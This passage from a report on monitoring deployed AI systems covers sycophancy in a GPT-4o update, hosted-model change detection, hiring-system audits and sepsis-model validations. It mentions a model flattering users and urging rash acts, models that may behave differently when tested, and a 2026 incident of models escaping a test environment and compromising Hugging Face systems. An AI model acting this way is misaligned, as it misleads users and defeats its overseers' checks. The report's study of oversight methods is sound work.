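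OpenAI had this problem on a large scale when it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

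OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which used fixed sets of questions, had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update based on the users' positive response, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

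The ratings that concealed the fault probably also contributed to it. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also measured ratings. A company that trains a model to earn good ratings can expect them to rise whether or not the answers improve, much as the care-management algorithm predicted costs well without finding the sickest patients. The blogger Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

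By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good. This account comes from the company and gives no test scores, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning signs were.

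If recruiters who read conversations feel that the assistant has become too eager to please, the employer should add a question about this to the rubric and grade some older conversations for comparison, even if the ratings are excellent.

### Changes on the provider's side

OpenAI did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. A deployer whose system runs on someone else's servers may face such changes at any time. The company that hosts the model can replace it with a new version, train it further, or compress it to save money. It can also rewrite the system prompt or tighten a filter that blocks certain replies, and its servers can develop faults. The employer deals with the software company rather than the host, and the software company may not know what has changed either.

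Such changes can break a working system. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a system may depend on a particular model in ways that no software checks. For example, if a new model writes dates differently, the calendar may misread them. They also cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. There was no public list of changes, and customers could not return to the earlier version.

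Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of such problems. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's servers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes to the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

| What went wrong | Dates | Share of traffic affected |
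|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | From 5 August 2025; fix from 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious mistakes in code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not given |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Not given |
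| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Not given |
| After an idle hour, the model kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Not given |
| A new instruction to be brief made its code worse | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Not given |

Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, so it didn't open an investigation until towards the end of the month. Its evaluations didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped,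 but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change.

In 2026, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The fault that deleted earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It affected only sessions idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Weeks of testing had found no problem with the instruction to be brief, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had announced the reduction in reasoning inside the product, so users could at least know about that change.

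A single deployer would have had even less chance of noticing the 0.8%. If the employer's assistant had used Claude Sonnet 4, with one request per conversation, about three of its 385 weekly conversations would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all three had been faulty, faulty conversations would have risen from about 10 to about 13 a week, which is within ordinary chance variation. In the hour when misrouting was worst, the employer would have had only two or three conversations.

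A fault can also affect customers unevenly, which an average does not show. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. On Amazon's platform, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Some deployers may therefore have had serious trouble while others had none, and neither group could have worked out the overall rate from its own traffic.

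### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

Customers can test for changes themselves by sending the same input repeatedly and checking whether the distribution of replies has changed. Comparing replies word for word isn't enough, because even an unchanged language model may answer the same question differently each time.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap test. It uses the probabilities that a model calculates for its next token, a word or part of a word. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the reply. The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in return and repeats this several times. Later the customer does the same again and calculates

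S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of different tokens. If three tokens have moved by 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, S is 0.10.

These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, for example because a server processes each request alongside others. The customer therefore mixes the results from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S, repeating the split perhaps a thousand times. If only eight of the thousand splits give a value of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.8%, and the model or its servers have probably changed.

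The researchers tried this on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. Given one changed and one unchanged model, the test gave the changed one the higher score about 92% of the time, compared with 88% and 67% for two older methods. Running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, while the older methods would cost $332 and $146. The test could detect a single step of further training, but had more difficulty detecting changes made with a common method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

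The researchers then monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They found none in OpenAI's 19 models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The suspected changes are therefore unconfirmed, although the researchers had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

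In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a test that detects model changes from replies alone. They designed it this way because only 23% of the hosted models they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The test uses inputs for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability. Even at the setting where a model should always choose the most likely token, such an input sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that the same token comes back every time.

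To find these inputs, the customer sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that give different answers. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and then three times each at every check. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a single input would cause many false alarms. All five inputs would give repeated tokens by chance in only about one check in a thousand. In tests on altered models, this method did about as well as the one based on log probabilities, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that also used only replies cost $67 and was slightly less accurate.

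The researchers found suitable inputs for 78% of 131 hosted models. In a separate trial, they checked 53 models daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Most of the models in these trials were cheap, and many had public weights, so changes may be more or less common among the models that large deployers use.

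These tests show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. A new graphics processor might trigger an alarm without making any reply worse. The tests can also miss serious faults. Fifteen test requests a day would rarely have encountered a fault that affected 0.8% of traffic. A test that went directly to the model would have missed all three of Anthropic's problems in 2026, because those were in the software around the model. The employer should therefore send its tests through the product its applicants use, if the software company allows this, or ask the company to run them.

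Providers can make such tests harder, on purpose or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out single-token requests. A provider could also identify test requests and answer them with the old model, although it would risk its reputation. Some models can recognise a test, so they may behave differently in tests than in live use, as Rao and colleagues point out.

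When a test raises an alarm, the employer should ask the software company what has changed, but act without waiting for an answer. Recruiters can grade 100 new conversations straight away, which is enough to detect a sharp rise in faults, say from 2.6% to 10%, but not a rise to 4%. They will need several hundred more to recalibrate the grader, and until then the employer should not compare its corrected fault rate with last month's.

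## Evidence from beyond the deployer's own traffic

The requests that reveal a changed model come from a tester rather than from applicants. Deployers can also obtain other evidence that their ordinary traffic lacks. They can reread cases the system rejected, link its outputs to records kept elsewhere, hear from the people it affects, or compare results with other users. All these methods take more work than reading logs, and each supplies only some of the missing evidence.

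### Probes

A probe is a test input with a known correct answer, sent to the live system. The ranking system compares applicants with one another, so the employer would have to send a complete invented vacancy, say 40 CVs for an accounting job, ten of which its experts consider suitable. If nine of those ten reach the top ten every week until March and then only six do, a change in applicants can't explain the drop, because the employer sends the same 40 CVs each time. Writing them might take two recruiters a few days. Someone then has to exclude the probes from all real totals and make sure that no invented applicant is invited to an interview.

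A fixed set of test CVs goes out of date. When the employer's accounting job changed, the system would have kept passing, because the answer key described the old job. The system may also learn the test CVs if the provider trains on its customers' inputs. The employer can reduce both problems by replacing ten of the 40 CVs each quarter with new ones that experts have judged by the job's current needs. The 30 it keeps help to explain a drop in accuracy. If they get the same scores as before but the system misjudges the new ones, the new CVs are harder or the job has changed. If the old ones get different scores too, the system has probably changed.

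Paired probes can isolate a single cause. The employer could send 40 CVs in two versions that differ only in a two-year career break. If the version with the break scores lower in at least 30 of the 40 pairs, the employer can conclude that the system penalises career breaks, because chance alone would produce that result only about one time in a thousand. The employer still would not know how many real applicants lose an interview because of the penalty.

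Probes can't measure the live error rate either. Somebody chose the 40 CVs, so even a year of perfect results doesn't give the upper bound that the rule of three gives for a random sample with no errors.

### Rereading a random sample of rejections

To learn how many suitable people the system rejects, the employer needs experts to read some of the rejected applications. In the example year used earlier, recruiters found 1,200 of the 2,000 forwarded applicants suitable. The provider promised a sensitivity of 80%. The employer draws 400 of the 18,000 rejected applications at random, and two experienced recruiters read each one without seeing its rank. They agree that 20 (5%) are suitable, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%.

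| | Suitable share of the rejected | Suitable people missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 3.3% | 590 | 67% |
| Estimate | 5% | 900 | 57% |
| Upper end of the interval | 7.6% | 1,370 | 47% |

The middle row is 1,200/(1,200 + 900). At the promised 80%, the system would have missed only 300 people, and the experts would have found about seven in their sample. The chance of finding 20 or more would have been less than one in 10,000. The whole range is also below the employer's own limit of 75%.

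At five minutes per reading, the audit takes about 67 hours. Its main weakness is the experts' judgement. Nearly all the rejected applicants are unsuitable, so even a low rate of wrong acceptances can noticeably change the result. If the experts wrongly accept 2% of unsuitable applicants, about eight of the 20 are mistakes and the sensitivity is about 69%. The experts may also apply a different standard from the recruiters who judged the forwarded applications. The employer can check this by mixing 100 unmarked forwarded applications into the pile. If the experts accept only 50 of those instead of about 60, then by the experts' standard 1,000 suitable people were forwarded, and the sensitivity is 53%.

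Before accusing the provider, the employer should check that the two figures measure the same thing. On this estimate there were 2,100 suitable applicants for 2,000 places, so even a perfect ranking could forward only 95% of them. To reach 80%, the system would have to forward 1,680 suitable people, a precision of 84%. If the provider tested it on vacancies with fewer suitable applicants, or forwarded the top fifth, the promise may be true but of little use to this employer.

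The employer should then check where the 20 suitable applications ranked. About 44 of the 400 applications will come from the 2,000 just below the cut-off. If 12 of the 20 are among those 44, forwarding twice as many applications would raise sensitivity to about 83%, although recruiters would have twice as much to read. If only two are, sensitivity would rise to about 61%, and the problem is the ranking rather than the cut-off.

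The employer should also look at who the 20 were. If five of them had taken career breaks, compared with one in twenty of all applicants, chance alone would produce at least that many less than one time in 300. Career breaks are more common among women, so the employer might then have to suspend the system under Article 26.

Without such a pattern, the employer can follow the rule it wrote down for results below 75%. It sends the provider the figures and the method, and recruiters read the next 1,000 applications in the ranking while the employer waits for an explanation. It can interview the 20 people if their vacancies are still open, or invite them to apply again. It can't identify the other 880 or so without reading the remaining 17,600 applications. After any correction, it should repeat the audit with a new random sample, because the provider would know the cases in the old one and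 could fix them individually.

### Outcomes recorded in other systems

Even an expert reading a CV can only predict how well the applicant will do in the job. To check whether highly ranked applicants do well, the employer can link application numbers to personnel records, such as reviews at the end of the probation period. This takes little work if both sets of records use the same numbers, but it covers only people the employer hired, and managers' reviews have their own biases.

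Hospitals are better placed to check a model's predictions, because they usually learn whether a patient became ill regardless of what the model predicted. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, built the model to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

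In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan compared the scores with patient records from 38,455 hospitalisations. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The researchers measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

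A hospital could have counted the alerts from its logs, but only the link to patient records revealed the missed cases.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. It objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before use. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers had cited the same 183 patients as evidence of failure, because they were only 7% of those with sepsis. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient found. A higher threshold would have meant fewer alerts but more missed cases, so tuning alone could not have solved the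 problem.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a correct answer. According to Singh, Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. He said this definition was less meaningful, though Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

### Did the alerts come before the doctors' own suspicion?

A correct sepsis warning is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy three times for the same patients, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

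| Scores included | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model did no better than chance before clinicians acted, but a hospital that compared every score with the final diagnosis would have found 0.87 and been satisfied. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria, so the doctors' own orders could have informed the model's scores. Part of the drop may be because less information is available about patients early in their stay. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* describes another study, using data from 2019 and 2020, that also found the model predicted sepsis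 long after clinicians had recognised and acted on it.

### The new model and its evaluations

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, development began in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted it. Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and the new model can be trained on each hospital's own data.

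Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version in live use on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This is a large improvement, because the original had failed on these early scores.

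Sites also differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, and precision at those settings ranged from 13% to 26%. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the hospital's sensitivity from 60% to 42%.

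In a live test, the alerts may also influence the outcome. Sepsis-3 depends partly on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can become more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test, which avoids this problem. For almost six months in 2024, the model scored 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without clinicians seeing the scores.

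The AUROC in the silent test was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The patients and scores were the same, but the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. At a setting that caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases, about one flagged encounter in nine was a real case. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75.

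Even the consensus definition may identify sepsis late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. In the test by Wong and colleagues, the median warning came between two and ten hours before that point, so some may have been too late to help. However, sepsis is easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward.

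Deployers also don't always act on the evidence. In August 2025, four years after the first validation, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations used the new model and more than 100 still used the original.

### Complaints and appeals

People affected by a decision can notice errors that the deployer's logs don't show. For example, a rejected job applicant may notice that the explanation she receives mentions a degree she doesn't have, and so reveal that the system used someone else's CV. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report infringements, who could include the employer's own recruiters.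 All three articles are in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law.

Handling complaints takes little work if few people complain, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of errors. If 90 of the 18,000 rejected applicants complained and the employer found that 18 of them were suitable, that would be 20% of complainants, compared with the audit's estimate of 5% of all rejected applicants. People with good reason to complain are more likely to do so, but most applicants never learn that they had a reason. The best candidates may not complain because they already have another job, and complaints made to an authority may not reach the employer. The employer should therefore use complaints to find kinds of failure, such as a form that doesn't work with a screen reader, and then use a random sample to measure how common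 each one is.

### Figures from other deployers and the provider

If an employer's recruiters find that only 50% of forwarded applicants are suitable, down from 60%, the employer can't tell from its own records whether the cause is local. If 30 other customers of the same provider see the same drop, the cause is probably the model or the labour market. If none do, the employer should look at its own form, advertisements and recruiters.

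Hospitals have made such comparisons. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a rise in sepsis alerts at many hospitals when the pandemic began. A hospital that looked only at its own alerts might have suspected a local fault. Pooling results also shows where a model works badly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined validations of the original sepsis model covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between sites. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, so a hospital can check for these factors before it buys the model.

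Organisations can pool results without sharing personal data. Wong and colleagues had each site run the same analysis on its own patients, then combined only the results. Employers could do the same with totals if they first agreed on what "suitable" means. Otherwise, they would be comparing their recruiters' standards instead of the system's ranking. The system can also fail for one customer even when the average is good.

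The provider is the obvious one to collect the figures. Article 72 doesn't oblige it to send the results back, so an employer that wants them should require them in the contract, for instance as a quarterly comparison of its own figures with the median customer's.

### Incident reports

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities. Its starting date is as unclear as that of Article 72. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how reporting would work:

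1. The deployer informs the provider within 24 hours, which is how the draft interprets "immediately" in Article 26. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties.
2. The provider reports to the authority within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days after a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first.
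3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could hide the cause.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of the report, and national authorities notify the Commission.

Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it fails to achieve the performance stated in its technical documentation. A sensitivity of 57% could therefore be a malfunction if the documentation states 80% under the same conditions. The malfunction would be a serious incident only if it also led to one of the harms in the Act's definition. The draft would count breaches of fundamental rights law only if they interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, a limit that is not in the Act's definition. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or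 gender. Missing nine hundred applicants with no such pattern would probably not be reportable.

The Commission invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and doesn't seem to have issued a final version.

Reports don't automatically reach other deployers. The draft describes no way to pass them on, and its section on the Commission's role is an unfinished note about an alert system for authorities. Other deployers would mostly hear of a problem when the provider corrects or withdraws the product, because Article 20 requires the provider to inform them where applicable. In the meantime, they can search public collections such as the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which relies largely on news reports. An employer that reads there about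 a ranking system that makes errors when names are identical can quickly write a probe for the same fault.

No one can calculate a failure rate from a collection of incident reports, because it doesn't record how often the systems worked and it misses many incidents. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects in 2006 and found that a median of 94% went unreported, even though doctors had long had official channels for reporting them. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI systems, partly because making one would require knowing the true number of incidents. Under-reporting could well be worse in recruitment, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection letter and has less reason than a patient with a rash to suspect that something went wrong.

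Legal definitions exclude further cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops also complained that organisations share little information about incidents, and asked for guidance on monitoring incidents.

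### Independent audits and field studies

An outside auditor can repeat the deployer's own checks without sharing its interest in a good result. The 2021 sepsis study is an example of what an outside check can add, because hospitals had used the model for years with little more than the vendor's figures. Auditors need access to records, cost more than internal staff and usually see only one period, so an audit done before a model change may not apply to the new version. Auditors paid by the provider or deployer also have a reason to please their client. Under Article 79, authorities can evaluate a system themselves if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. Under Article 82, they can demand corrections even if the system complies with the Act.

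Field studies examine what happens when people use the system, and the best ones compare work with and without it. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, a team that introduced Epic's sepsis warnings describes randomly assigning about 600 patients to standard care with or without the warnings. After five months, the team concluded that it would be unethical to withhold the warnings from other emergency patients. The team was judging its own project, and it attributes much of its success to the way staff responded. Even so, the example suggests that accuracy studies are not enough to judge a system, because a mediocre model may still help if it leads a hospital to reorganise its care, and an accurate one may achieve nothing if staff ignore it.

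Watching recruiters work for two days, or interviewing people who decided not to apply, is cheaper than a trial. Such studies are small, though, and people may behave better when someone is watching.

### What it is reasonable to ask of a deployer

An audit of 67 hours would take less than 5% of the time that the ranking saves this employer, since one recruiter would need 1,500 hours to read all 18,000 rejected applications at five minutes each. A deployer that can't spare 5% of the time saved has probably overestimated the savings.

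Privacy limits what a deployer may do, but it mostly affects how the audit is designed. If the employer samples about 33 rejected applications a month instead of 400 at the end of the year, it can delete the rest sooner. Tracing rejected applicants through other employers' records would reveal much more about the good candidates it missed, but would be very hard to justify to people who never agreed to it.

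Providers may refuse to disclose how a system works because it is a trade secret. In the sepsis case, Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the researchers complained about "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", while Epic maintained that its customers had complete transparency. But a hospital can measure how often a model is right without knowing its formula. The Michigan researchers needed the scores and the patients' records, both of which a hospital has. Secrecy does more harm when someone has to find the cause of an error. Contracts can also forbid customers from publishing their results, and a buyer should refuse such a clause.

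Small deployers have a better case for using evidence from beyond their own traffic. A firm that receives 400 applications a year might reject 360. If reviewers reread 60 of those and found three suitable applicants, the share of suitable people among all 360 could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 14%. The firm may also have nobody who can calculate that range. But fifty such firms could each have 20 rejected applications reread, and the provider or a trade association could do the statistics. If the reviewers found 50 suitable people among the 1,000, the range would be about 4% to 6.5%, provided that the firms were similar and used the same definition of "suitable".

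It would be sensible for the provider to supply probes, methods and comparisons, and for each deployer to supply local judgements of what was correct. Providers have the engineers, the legal duty under Article 72 and figures from many customers, and 500 employers writing their own probes would duplicate work. But the provider doesn't know which of this employer's rejected applicants were suitable, or that the employer's accounting job has changed. In the sepsis study, hospitals using the same product needed very different thresholds.

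The effort should also depend on how much harm an error could do and whether it can be undone. Article 72's proportionality principle is written for providers, but it is a reasonable guide for deployers too. The employer might run probes weekly, reread rejections once a year and after each major change, and commission an outside study only if those results conflict. A hospital whose model can delay treatment needs more, starting with a silent test before anyone relies on the scores.

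The deployer's own traffic is enough to show whether the service works, whether the inputs have changed and whether anyone has broken a rule that software can check. It is also enough to measure accuracy for systems like the forecast of next week's applications, where the right answers soon arrive without extra work. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to answer each of the other questions.

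| Monitoring question | Least evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every application receive a rank on time? | The deployer's own logs |
| Have the applications changed? | Own logs, compared with a fixed reference period |
| Has the provider changed the model? | Identical probes sent at regular intervals |
| Does the ranking react to a name or a career break? | Paired probes that differ only in that detail |
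| How many forwarded applicants are suitable? | Recruiters' judgements, made without seeing the rank |
| How many suitable applicants does the system reject? | Expert rereading of a random sample of rejections |
| Does a high rank predict good work? | Personnel records, including those of some people hired despite a low rank |
| Do warnings come before staff would have noticed? | Outcome records with the time of the first human action |
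| Do people decide better with the system than without it? | A randomised comparison, with outcomes |
| Do recruiters notice the system's mistakes? | Planted errors for invented applicants |
| Does the system miss more suitable people in a small group? | Expert rereading of extra cases from that group, or pooled totals |
| Is a problem local or shared? | The same figures from other deployers or the provider |
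| How common is a very rare failure? | Pooled records from many deployers, checked for that failure |
| Which kinds of failure has nobody thought of? | Complaints, incident reports and field studies, though none of them can give a complete list |
| Who decides not to apply because of the system? | Interviews or surveys of people outside the applicant pool |
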